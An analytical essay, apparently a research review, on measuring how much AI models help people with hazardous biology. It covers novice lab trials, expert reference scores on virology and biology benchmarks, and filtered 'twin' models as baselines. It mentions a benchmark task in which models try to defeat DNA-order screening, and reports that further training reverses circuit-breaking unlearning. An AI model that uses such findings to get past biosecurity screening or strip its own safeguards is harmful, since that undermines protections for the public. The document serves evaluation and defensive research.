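The counts also don't show whether the models or their users caused the planning errors. Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, which suggests that the models caused the errors. Hong and colleagues had also seen signs of this. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones. Since the internet group succeeded at about the same rate overall, its members must have had problems too. Recoding their notebooks in the same way would show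 whether they planned worse but worked better than people with models, or failed at the same steps.

Evaluators should record what participants do as well as what they ask for. Participants can list the right material on a request form, and so have access to it, without knowing that it is right.

### Tasks that can't show a difference

In the Los Alamos study, researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that takes about three days. Five had the internet and OpenAI's model o1, and five had only the internet. Each person had two attempts.

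| Outcome | With model | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Measurement confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Chance could easily have produced the apparent threefold uplift in the first row. If the model made no difference and the same four people would have finished anyway, at least three of them would end up in the model group about one time in four. In each of the other two rows, the groups differ by one person.

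Specialists also gave brief guidance to participants who got stuck, so the second attempts measure how novices perform with some expert help. If the internet group received more of that help, the guidance would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

The Los Alamos researchers concluded that their task had low resolving power, because people without the model could mostly complete it. If 95% of a control group passes, even a perfect model can raise the pass rate by only five percentage points. The researchers recommend tasks that few or no people in the control group can complete. Hong and colleagues' trial shows that a task can also be too hard to reveal a model's help. When a task contains several obstacles, a model may help people past one of them without changing the pass rate, because another still stops nearly everyone.

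A test run with a few novices should show whether a task is far too easy or too hard, but it may not be enough to predict the success rate. Hong and colleagues did pilot work and consulted experts, but still expected three times as many successes in the internet group as they got. They suggest larger pilots or longer trials. The Los Alamos researchers propose making an easy task harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples. This should separate the groups better, but evaluators would have to check that the obstacles resemble ones a real attacker would meet.

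They also recommend splitting a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before, which would help more with the problem that Rodriguez and colleagues uncovered. In the DNA task, an evaluator could record each participant's plan and then give everybody the right materials and method. The first segment would measure planning, and the second would measure hands-on skill in the whole group, so the evaluator would no longer have to guess how people with wrong plans would have done.

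In this design, once the researchers have handed out the correct plan, they can't observe whether those participants would have completed the whole task unaided. To find that out as well, they need a separate group that works from start to finish without correction.

### Hands or advice

Some of the evidence suggests that hands-on skill is a barrier. Of the 29 people with models who had a workable plan for the DNA task, 17 still failed. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, probably because a video can show what a healthy sample or a steady hand looks like. Over time, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

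Trained scientists may be finding something similar. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. This is only indirect evidence about novices, because experienced researchers already have most of the practical skill a beginner would want from a model and so may have less to gain.

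The trial also supports the claim that people can learn basic skills quickly. Without a teacher or a model, 78% of the internet group learned to measure small volumes accurately, and 55% kept cells alive to the required standard. Hong and colleagues found that non-verbal reasoning predicted success with the cells, while earlier biology experience did not. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had about twice the odds of success. But the trial excluded anyone with substantial experience, so it can't show how much years of practice would have helped.

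The trial's results also weaken Olvera's arithmetic, which assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others. Participants had to succeed with the cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who produced the virus and assembled the DNA had completed the core sequence. In the internet group, 12% produced the virus and 18% assembled the DNA. If these successes had been independent, one or two of the 76 people would have done both, but five did. In the model group, about two people were expected to do both, and four did.

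The same people tended to succeed across tasks, so multiplying average success rates underestimates the chance that an unusually able novice completes every step. But Olvera is right that a real project has more steps than the trial did. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory, left out the work of acquiring materials and tested the skills as separate tasks, so their success rates don't account for several difficult problems that a real project would involve.

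The main evidence that the models gave poor advice comes from the DNA task, where wrong advice affected a step that required no hands-on skill. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and answer badly written questions much better. If so, the lack of uplift on this task was partly due to the models available in the summer of 2025.

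But better advice alone doesn't show how much novices would gain. The analysis and the essay by Jia and colleagues both come from SecureBio and share an author, so they shouldn't count as two independent assessments.

Poor use of the models may also have contributed. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what was going wrong. But people who used the models more did not clearly do better with the cells. That estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit, and people may have used the models most when they were struggling.

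The evidence so far suggests that novices had trouble both planning the work and carrying it out, and that the importance of each obstacle differed between tasks. Better planning advice could plausibly double the success rate for assembling DNA, but the trial gives no comparable estimate for producing the virus. Even for the DNA task, the recoded figures imply that most people with a workable plan would not succeed within the eight weeks.

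### What no trial had tested by late 2026

As of early November 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have tested novices in a laboratory with that year's models. Participants in the Active Site trial gained access to GPT-5 after the trial began and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the trial's last week, but they did most of their work with earlier models. The claim that newer models would produce more uplift is therefore a prediction, supported by the better answers those models give.

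In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors writes that developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. He considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money, and proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether faster written tests still predict laboratory results. He thinks this approach is acceptable only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release. It would not work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take it back.

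None of the published trials tested whether models help teams of experts with new work. METR expects this to be much harder to study because experts are scarce and success at original research is difficult to define. The trials also didn't follow novices through a whole project that included finding materials and setting up a laboratory. The Active Site trial lasted only eight weeks, so it can't show what somebody could achieve after using a model daily for a year.

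Different equipment might also change the result. OhmyNews' *천재의 시대는 끝나고 AI 장비의 시대가 온다* (2026), a Korean news article, describes glasses with a camera that let a model watch an experiment and warn the wearer about mistakes. According to the article, complete beginners wearing them produced results within a week that a professor could not tell apart from those of a researcher with ten years' experience. If true, this would undermine the idea that a model can't pass on hands-on skill. But the article mentions no control group, so it is unclear how well the beginners would have done with a good video instead.

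A new trial would need its own internet-only group, even if it repeated the Active Site tasks exactly. The 2025 results show roughly what success rate to expect, but the new novices might be more or less able, and public sources may have improved since then. If novices with a 2026 model did better than the 2025 internet-only group, some of the gain could come from these differences rather than the model.

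## Choosing and reading the expert reference

An internet-only group shows what novices can do without a model. To find out how much a task depends on training, an evaluator also needs specialists to attempt it. If the specialists do much better than the novices, a model that scores near the specialists is performing at a level that people usually take years to reach. If the two groups score about the same, even a high model score is weak evidence of specialist knowledge. The groups may score the same because the task is so easy that school science is enough, so hard that nobody can do it, or so poorly written that experts disagree about the answer.

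The WMDP test may have too small a gap between expert scores and scores reached without any knowledge. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives an expert average of 60% on the test, while always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. If experts also average 60% on those questions, training adds only 14 points to what people can score without reading the question.

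Experts averaged 38% on BioLP-bench, according to the same commentary, compared with the 79% on ProtocolQA mentioned earlier. A model that scored 50% on both would be well above the experts on BioLP-bench and well below them on ProtocolQA, so "expert level" means little without the name of the test and the conditions under which the experts took it.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, has 322 questions about virology experiments. Each describes a laboratory problem and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and 221 include an image. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists, with almost six years of research experience on average, submitted more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited them without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then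 removed the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search.

That last step widens the gap between novices and experts by design. Novices with internet access later scored 5.1%, but they were answering questions that SecureBio had kept because similar people couldn't answer them. The test also leaves out the many problems virologists face that an internet search would solve.

For the expert reference, virologists answered questions that matched their declared specialities and that they had not written or reviewed. They could use the internet (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Their average score was 22.1%.

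According to SecureBio, Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. Later models moved further ahead. The most recent score in the table comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI released that model to a limited set of organisations in June 2026.

| Model | Score on the full test | Share of experts the model beat |
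|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | 52.0% | All |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% | All |

The last column compares the model with each expert on that expert's own set of questions. This measure reaches its maximum once a model outscores every expert, which SecureBio first observed with Gemini 3.1 Pro. After that, only the raw score shows whether new models are improving.

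### What "beats most experts" means

Although o3 beat 94% of the virologists, it still got more than half of the questions wrong. Both were possible because the experts' scores were low, which could have several explanations.

One is the all-or-nothing scoring. In the earlier example with ten statements per question, the expert's score of 22% would correspond to judging 86% of the statements correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 54% to judging 94% correctly. Counted by statement, the model's lead shrinks from 32 points to 8, although it makes fewer than half as many errors as the expert.

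Another reason is the answer key, which records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse at identifying this consensus than it had expected, while models were surprisingly good at it, probably because their training data contain the views of many specialists. An expert who disagrees with the key may be wrong, or may know a method that works just as well. SecureBio also found that models consistently disagreed with the key in a few cases, and it is unclear how to score a model once experts' answers are no longer reliable.

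Time probably matters too. SecureBio's account doesn't state how long the experts had, but any practical time limit for a test excludes much of what virologists do when an experiment fails. Its author, a virologist, recalls showing pictures of cells and notebook pages to several colleagues. A specialist can also repeat the experiment with an extra control and return to the problem the next day. The 22.1% therefore measures how well a specialist working alone answers a written question, and a virology laboratory would probably do better.

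The result does support the narrower claim that, for a written troubleshooting question of this kind, a leading model's answer is more likely than a single specialist's to match the expert consensus. Such an answer could be valuable to a novice who has no specialist to ask.

Ho and Berg consider the test much more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it covers practical knowledge that textbooks often leave out, but they think a high score does not settle how large the risk is. AI Frontiers goes much further, arguing that public models with these skills increase the risk by orders of magnitude, since hundreds of millions of people could use them, compared with a few hundred virologists from top programmes. The argument assumes that people with access to the model effectively have the virologist's skills. The laboratory trial in the previous section gives reason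 to doubt this, since novices with models did not complete the core tasks more often than novices without them.

### Three computer tasks and 34 expert scores

The virology test has models answer questions, but models can also use software to carry out tasks. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on three biology tasks of this kind. In Fragment Design, the model designs short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join together. Screening Evasion tests whether a model can defeat the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders, and the researchers withheld the task's instructions for safety reasons. In Liquid Handling Robot, the model writes a program that makes a laboratory robot assemble DNA.

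The experts needed a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. They also needed at least a year of relevant laboratory experience and two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours per task, received $200 for each one they finished and could not use AI. They worked 175 hours in total.

Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and exclude attempts that a model refused.

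| Task | Experts scored | Experts' average | Range of model averages | Models in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 12 | 0.33 | 0.70–1.00 | 8 |
| Screening Evasion | 13 | 0.22 | 0.39–0.78 | 4 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.51–1.00 | 8 |

Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. On Screening Evasion, this can only apply to the models that answered, because three of the eight refused every attempt and a fourth refused 90%. Three models also refused at least half of the attempts at Fragment Design, so their scores on that task measure what they can do when they answer, which may differ from what a user would get.

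The median is also a very low bar on at least one task. The paper reports averages rather than medians, but it also gives each model's rank among the experts, which is enough to estimate the median for Fragment Design. Five of the 12 experts scored about 0.75 or higher, four of them close to 0.75 and one a perfect 1.00. Those five scores add up to about 4, which already accounts for the group average of 0.33 (4/12), so the other seven experts must have scored almost nothing. A model could therefore beat the median expert with any score above roughly zero, even though five of the 12 experts did at least as well as three of the models.

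The experts' scores split between success and complete failure, which suggests that many failed on one decisive step. Liu and colleagues found errors in both biology and programming, and corrected simple typing errors such as wrong indentation before scoring. They acknowledge that an expert would normally design DNA fragments by hand or with a dedicated web tool instead of writing a program. Novices with only the internet scored 16.7% on a version of this task, half the experts' average. If the scoring was comparable, the task may depend on programming skill as much as on training in biology.

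Other differences between the conditions affect the comparison. The experts' instructions contained more hints about biology and method, which should have helped them. But the researchers rewrote the instructions several times to get the best performance from models, and gave the models a simulator for testing their robot programs, which the experts' instructions don't mention. In a separate trial on a real robot, o4-mini received error messages until its program ran, and all three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. Its success rate was lower in the simulated task, where it did not always check its work. Experts might also have benefited from running and correcting their programs.

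#### Weaker results on an unfamiliar problem

Models did worst on Screening Evasion, which has no published procedure to follow. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models apply established methods at an expert level but are weaker at finding creative solutions to new problems. Experts averaged almost the same on this task and the robot task (0.22 and 0.20), so the difference between the models' scores on the two tasks doesn't simply reflect what people find hard.

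However, the comparison should include only models that attempted both. The four models that answered Screening Evasion averaged about 0.55 on it, compared with 0.70 on the robot task and 0.85 on Fragment Design. Qwen3.5 scored 0.57 on both Screening Evasion and the robot task, so the evidence for a weakness in new reasoning comes mainly from the other three models on one task.

### Working time as the reference

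Instead of asking how many tasks experts complete, an evaluator can measure how long they take. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, did this for METR with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The tasks ranged from seconds to many hours of human work. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

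$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time successful people took, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The model therefore succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*, which the researchers call its 50% time horizon. For o3, *h* was about 110 minutes.

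This reference can keep rising as models improve if evaluators have longer tasks with reliable human times. But the result depends on whose time they measure. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from one of METR's software projects and compared their times with those of the code's maintainers.

| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes |
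| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.5 | 93 minutes |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 88 minutes |

The contractors were skilled professionals, but they had to learn how this project worked and sometimes what its tools did. They took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers largely because the code was unfamiliar, so the ratio would be a poor measure of their ability. If all tasks were like problem 1, a model that solved half of them would have a time horizon of 81 minutes measured against contractors but 5 minutes measured against maintainers.

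The last column suggests that unfamiliarity mostly adds a fixed amount of time. The contractors needed roughly an hour to an hour and a half more than the maintainers, whether the job took a maintainer 5 minutes or 20. If the same amount were added to a job that takes a maintainer eight hours, a contractor would take only about 1.2 times as long. Four problems are too few to establish this, and the contractor's solution to problem 8 still needed changes, so finishing it would have taken longer. But the factor of 18 shouldn't be applied to long projects without more evidence.

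The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. Problem 11 involved writing simple comments in ten files, but the models never completed it in about 30 attempts. Kwa and colleagues observed that the models usually knew the tools but had trouble with the project's wider context, whereas contractors often didn't know the tools.

A virologist who answers a written question about someone else's failed experiment is in a similar position to the contractors. She has the general skill but hasn't seen the equipment or the earlier results. Her score may therefore underestimate how well she would solve the same problem in her own laboratory.

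### How each choice moves the reference

| Choice | Makes the model look stronger | Makes the model look weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of expert scores | Median individual | Best individual or pooled team |
| Field | Neighbouring field | Own speciality |
| Familiarity with the setting | Outsider | Person who works there |
| Time | Minutes | Days |
| Tools | Unfamiliar software, no colleagues | Usual software, colleagues or AI |
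| Pay | Flat fee | Bonus for correct answers |

#### Median, best or team

A pooled team could change who wins on the virology test. Suppose that three experts vote on each statement and that each judges a share *q* correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$q^2(3 - 2q)$$

With ten statements per question, an expert who scores 22.1% has a *q* of 0.86. The team's majority vote would then be correct on about 95% of the statements and 58% of the questions, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol gets right. With only four statements per question, the team would get 34% of the questions right, well below the model's score. The benefit of voting would probably be smaller in both cases, because virologists with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

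The best individual expert's score is a less reliable standard, particularly when experts answer few questions. If 30 equally good experts each answer ten questions, with a 22% chance of getting each one right, the chance that at least one gets half or more right is about 77%. That person would look like an exceptional virologist only by luck. On another of SecureBio's tests, the only expert whom GPT-5.5 did not outperform had answered just two questions.

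#### Field and time

If the experts come from a neighbouring field, a model may outscore them even though it would lose to specialists in the field being tested. On GPQA, the early system based on GPT-4 slightly outscored specialists from other fields but fell far short of specialists in the question's own field. Records of recent work are more reliable than self-declared specialities, since somebody may list a technique they last used years ago.

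More time usually helps people, so a short limit favours the model. The time limit probably constrained the ABC-Bench experts. They spent 175 hours in total, or almost five hours per attempt if that total includes the two incomplete submissions that the researchers excluded. Liu and colleagues suspect that early feedback would also have raised scores, because experts might have spent less time on research and more on checking their programs.

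#### Tools and pay

Allowing experts to use AI raises the reference score but makes it harder to interpret, since part of the score may come from a model. Some of METR's participants on eight-hour machine learning tasks had AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised their scores. Experts should work without AI if the reference is meant to show what their training alone provides, but allowing AI makes sense for a comparison with current professional practice.

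Pay can change results even when it depends on success. METR offered bonuses for completing tasks and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues found that this encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. People could be paid for up to eight hours per task, but their own 50% time horizon was about 1.5 hours. Taken literally, this would put o3 ahead of the professionals who provided its reference. The researchers consider the human figure artificially low and use only the times of successful attempts. But people who would have needed longest often fail or give up, so the recorded times are too short and make the models look weaker.

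#### Matching the reference to the claim

An evaluator who claims that a model surpasses experts should compare the model with a strong reference, such as a team working in its own field for several days. A weak reference is more convincing for the claim that a model falls short of experts, because a model that can't match a typical specialist working alone for an hour is unlikely to match a well-prepared team.

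Neither comparison determines what level of performance should trigger safeguards. AI Frontiers objects that some companies set their thresholds so high that a virologist, who could do serious harm, would score too low to cause concern. This is a good argument against waiting for a model to beat the best experts.

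## Using a model trained without the hazardous material as the comparison

People differ from a language model in much more than their knowledge of one hazardous subject. A novice may score lower than a model on a virology test because she knows no virology, but also because she reads more slowly, has forgotten her school chemistry or has little practice with such tests. A closer comparison is a second model trained on the same data without the hazardous text, which should otherwise match the original.

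Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, has no counterpart trained on unfiltered data. Its developers left some viral genomes out of the training data, and researchers later improved some of its dual-use abilities by training it further on those genomes. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering. We therefore can't tell how much ability the filtering removed.

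O'Brien and colleagues built their filtered models as a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They also released the filtered models so that others could study the effects of removing part of the training data. As of November 2026, nobody seems to have explicitly proposed in print using one as a stand-in for a novice. The nearest precedent is research on contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the test questions in training. According to *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026), researchers typically detect contamination by comparing the model with a clean reference model. Comparing a model with a filtered version extends this idea from a set of questions to a whole subject.

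### Building the twin

O'Brien and colleagues first trained an unfiltered model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They trained it on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from English web pages, then on 50 billion more in a final stage. Half of the final-stage tokens came from web pages, and most of the rest came from academic papers, instruction examples and Wikipedia articles. The filtered models have the same design and settings.

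The filter has up to two steps. The first flags any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. The researchers compiled this list by having a language model pick out terms from 15,231 papers that the makers of WMDP had labelled as close to biological threats. In the second step, a classifier (a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents) checks the flagged documents and clears those it classifies as harmless.

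For the first 500 billion tokens, the researchers used no classifier for either of their main filtered models and removed every document flagged by the keyword list, which was 8.42% of the documents, or about 34.5 million. The two models differ only in the final stage. The strong filter again used keywords alone and removed 9.36% of the documents, while the weak filter also used the classifier and removed 4.96%. In the weak version, the researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

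A model trained on less text might do worse for that reason alone, so the researchers trained the filtered models on 550 billion tokens, the same number as the unfiltered model. This took slightly more than one pass through the remaining text. The filtered models therefore saw some documents twice, which is a small exception to the rule that only the hazardous text should differ.

### Checking that nothing else changed

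If filtering had made the twin worse at everything, its low score in biology would not show that it lacked biological facts. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this with four general tests: MMLU and HellaSwag, which appeared earlier, PIQA, which covers physical common sense, and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. People can guess that word only if they have read the whole passage.

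The table gives scores from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page where the research organisation EleutherAI publishes the models. The two biology columns show scores on the cleaned versions of WMDP-Bio, where guessing yields 25%. The extra-weak filter used the classifier throughout and removed only documents the classifier rated more likely hazardous than not. The last two rows show models that the researchers altered after training, using methods described below.

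| Model | Documents removed, main stage / final stage | Robust biology questions | Biology answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Extra-weak filter | 0.94% / 2.02% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% / 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% / 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | None | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
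| Unfiltered, circuit breaking with adversarial training | None | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |

The strong filter lowered the two biology scores by 8 and 12 points but the general average by only half a point. This is good evidence that the filter did not damage the model broadly. It is weaker evidence that the filtered and unfiltered models reason equally well, because none of the four tests requires much scientific reasoning. The unfiltered model also scores only 45% on MMLU. If neither model can reason well about difficult science, a test won't show whether filtering made the model worse at it.

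The average also hides a difference on LAMBADA, where the model with the weak filter scored 54% and both the unfiltered model and the one with the strong filter scored 47%. The weakly filtered model may therefore be better at using information in a passage, which is what an open-book test measures. Missing biology probably isn't the cause, since the unfiltered model's score fell from 63% to 47% during the final stage of training. An evaluator who wants a matched pair would do better to use the strong filter, or to train each version several times and see how much the scores vary by chance.

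### With and without the passage

To test whether the filtered models could use facts they had not learned, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, one for each of 1,000 abstracts of papers on hazard-related biology. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could answer without the abstract and that non-experts would find hard without it but trivial with it. The instructions also told Claude which letter the correct answer should have and asked it to avoid making that answer the longest, which removes two of the usual clues.

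The researchers showed the scores in a bar chart without exact values. According to their summary, the filtered model scored close to random chance closed-book but did much better open-book, where it nearly matched the unfiltered model.

Both models had the passages, unlike in the invented example, so the comparison is fair. The remaining gap was small, which means the filtered model had lost mostly facts and kept the ability to use them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that some gap remained because the best answers combine a passage with what a model already knows. For example, an abstract may name a technique without explaining it, and only the unfiltered model would know what the technique does.

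An evaluator could read other results in the same way, provided that the original scores well above the floor.

| Twin without the passage | Twin with the passage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near the guessing floor | Close to the original | The original relied on facts from the removed text, and the twin can use them |
| Near the guessing floor | Well below the original | The filter also removed background knowledge needed to understand the passage, or did wider damage |
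| Close to the original | Close to the original | The original did not need the removed text; reasoning, ordinary biology, leaked text or clues may explain its score |

How much reasoning the first result demonstrates depends on how hard the questions are. If a non-expert finds them trivial with the abstract, a model may only have to locate the right sentence. But Claude was instructed to write challenging, doctoral-level questions that need "solid background knowledge" even with the paper at hand, and such questions are unlikely to be trivial for a non-expert. Giving a sample to human novices, with and without the abstract, would show how hard the questions are and whether the twin resembles a novice.

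Each passage also contained the answer and nothing misleading. The twin would presumably do worse if it had to search the web, so its open-book score is closer to a best case than to an estimate of its performance with a search engine.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues thought that a filtered model with a search tool would offer little uplift, because a person could use the search tool directly. O'Brien has since changed his mind, and in a LessWrong post (O'Brien, 2026) he attributes the earlier view to thinking of models as chatbots. He notes that he can write code himself but still gains a great deal from models that run his experiments around the clock. A filtered model that succeeds with a search tool may therefore provide real uplift.

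### Why an unlearned model is a poor novice

Training a twin from scratch is expensive, so researchers may instead try to remove the hazardous knowledge from the finished model, which is called unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such method, circuit breaking, which trains small additions to the model on harmless and hazardous text. The additions are trained to leave the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless text and to push it in an unrelated direction on hazardous text, which scrambles the model's processing of the subject. A variant adds adversarial training, in which the researchers disturb the model's internal activity to bring the unwanted behaviour back and then train against it.

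A low closed-book score can mean that the knowledge is absent or that something is blocking it, so these scores alone don't show which model is the better novice. Circuit breaking lowered the unfiltered model's score on the robust questions to 29.5%, and the variant lowered it to 27.4%, while neither filtered model scored below 34%.

Further training distinguishes the two. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which should teach them almost nothing about biological threats. The filtered models' biology scores did not rise, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, so the circuit-broken model evidently still had the knowledge. After training on 24,453 hazard-related papers instead, the circuit-broken model soon scored as well as the unfiltered model. The filtered models also improved, but were still behind after 10,000 training steps, or about 300 million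 tokens.

An evaluator can use the Wikipedia test to check any proposed twin. If unrelated training raises the twin's score on hazardous topics more than the original's, the twin probably had knowledge that its earlier score didn't show. The filtered models are still usable even though they improve after training on the relevant papers, because a novice who studies a subject should improve too.

Circuit breaking also impairs a model's use of supplied text. Filtered models with circuit breaking added often failed open-book questions even though the answer was in the passage. Using the table above, an evaluator would conclude that they lacked background knowledge or had suffered wider damage. But after further training on the relevant papers, they did well on the open-book test. That improvement alone could mean that the papers had taught them new facts. However, filtered models without circuit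 breaking had done well with the passages from the start, so circuit breaking had blocked an ability that the models still had. This does not happen to a human novice who reads a clear explanation.

A more durable method could have a similar drawback. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also periodically trained the model to become worse at predicting such text. At one billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as much further training on medical papers to match an unfiltered model's predictions as a model that had only been filtered. This resistance is useful in a safeguard because it makes tampering harder, but it is a defect in a baseline because the model is unusually slow to learn medicine, as well as ignorant of it. An evaluator would want a comparison model that learns medicine about as fast as it learns other subjects.

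Teaching a model false facts seems no better. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite hazard-related papers to make them wrong, then mixed these versions into the final stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on biology tests. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit clues in the questions.

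### How much ordinary biology the filter removes

A keyword filter can't separate hazardous biology from the harmless biology around it. The published sample of its terms includes "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells", so the filter would have removed a vaccine page that mentioned both. On a test set of labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the hazard-related ones, but only 58% of the documents it caught were hazard-related. Given the size of the test set, these figures imply that the list also caught just over half of the harmless documents, most of which were general biology papers.

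The models with the strong and weak filters may therefore know less biology than many human novices. Gupta and colleagues' biology volunteers had all taken a college-level course, so they would probably know some of the immunology and microbiology that the keyword list removed. If an evaluator compares a model with an otherwise identical model that has never seen this material, part of the gap between them reflects an ordinary education in biology.

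The extra-weak filter gives an idea of how large that part could be. It removed about a ninth as many documents from the main stage as the other two filters, yet it produced more than half of the fall in both biology scores. The rest of the fall could come from harmless biology that the broader filters removed, or from hazardous documents that the narrow one missed. Training one twin with a narrow filter and another with a broad one would give a range for how much a model's score depends on hazardous text. The strictness of the filter has the same function as the maximum qualifications in a human study, and evaluators should choose it to match the person they have in mind.

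#### Text that gets through

Some hazardous material will pass any filter. If the keyword list catches 98% of hazardous documents on the web, as it did among the labelled documents, and the classifier's estimate that 0.94% of the documents were hazardous is correct, then almost 80,000 hazardous documents remained in the training data. The true number could be much higher, because most of the labelled documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, and a forum post that describes the same idea in everyday words may not contain two of the listed terms.

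*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) proposes two checks for leakage in models trained on biological data. The first measures how much computing it takes to recover the excluded knowledge through further training. The second looks for that knowledge in the model's internal representations, where it may be present even if it doesn't show in the model's answers. Either check could also help with language models. A comparison model that recovers the subject after very little training probably already had some of that knowledge.

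### Twins for larger models

The published filtered and unfiltered models are far weaker than the models that worry evaluators. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and spent the rest of their budget on additional filtered versions. EleutherAI warns that the models don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves, because they weren't trained as assistants. They can answer multiple-choice questions, but they couldn't help a novice plan an experiment or carry out a long computer task.

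It is unclear whether the results would hold for a leading model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites experiments by Rathi and Radford on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering hurt performance on the removed subject more as models got larger. A commenter on LessWrong expects filtering to hurt performance less once models can reason well, because a model that has never seen a description of a weapon might still work one out from general physics and chemistry. Preventing this would require removing the physics and chemistry too. O'Brien now also doubts that aggressive filtering will keep working as models improve, and worries that his paper made it look too promising.

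Both views could be right, because small models can hardly reason their way to a missing fact, so making them larger mainly helps them remember more of what they see. If a twin reconstructs the removed facts, the safeguard has failed. The same result would be important for a baseline because it would show how far general reasoning can replace stored knowledge, though the evaluator would first have to rule out leakage.

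Evidence from developers is still thin. O'Brien reports that Anthropic found similar benefits from filtering in 2025, but that OpenAI had negative results that are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. He also says that the Chinese company Moonshot filtered data to limit the hacking ability of a new Kimi model, but the effects on the company's private tests look weak to him. Even when filtering works, the filtered model is a useful baseline only if the developer has also trained an unfiltered model of the same design.

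Few developers will want to pay to train both a model and its filtered twin. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing that O'Brien and colleagues needed for training, but each of their models took about 15,600 hours of processor time, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. The contract for all their training runs came to $476,000. A model that needs 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly 3,200 times as many as one of theirs, would take about 50 million hours on the same chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, its twin would cost about $100 million before any training to make it an assistant.

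Starting the twin late in training would save most of that money, but the twin would inherit nearly all of the knowledge it is supposed to lack. The unfiltered model got 36.1% on the separately scored biology answers before the final stage of training and 36.3% at the end.

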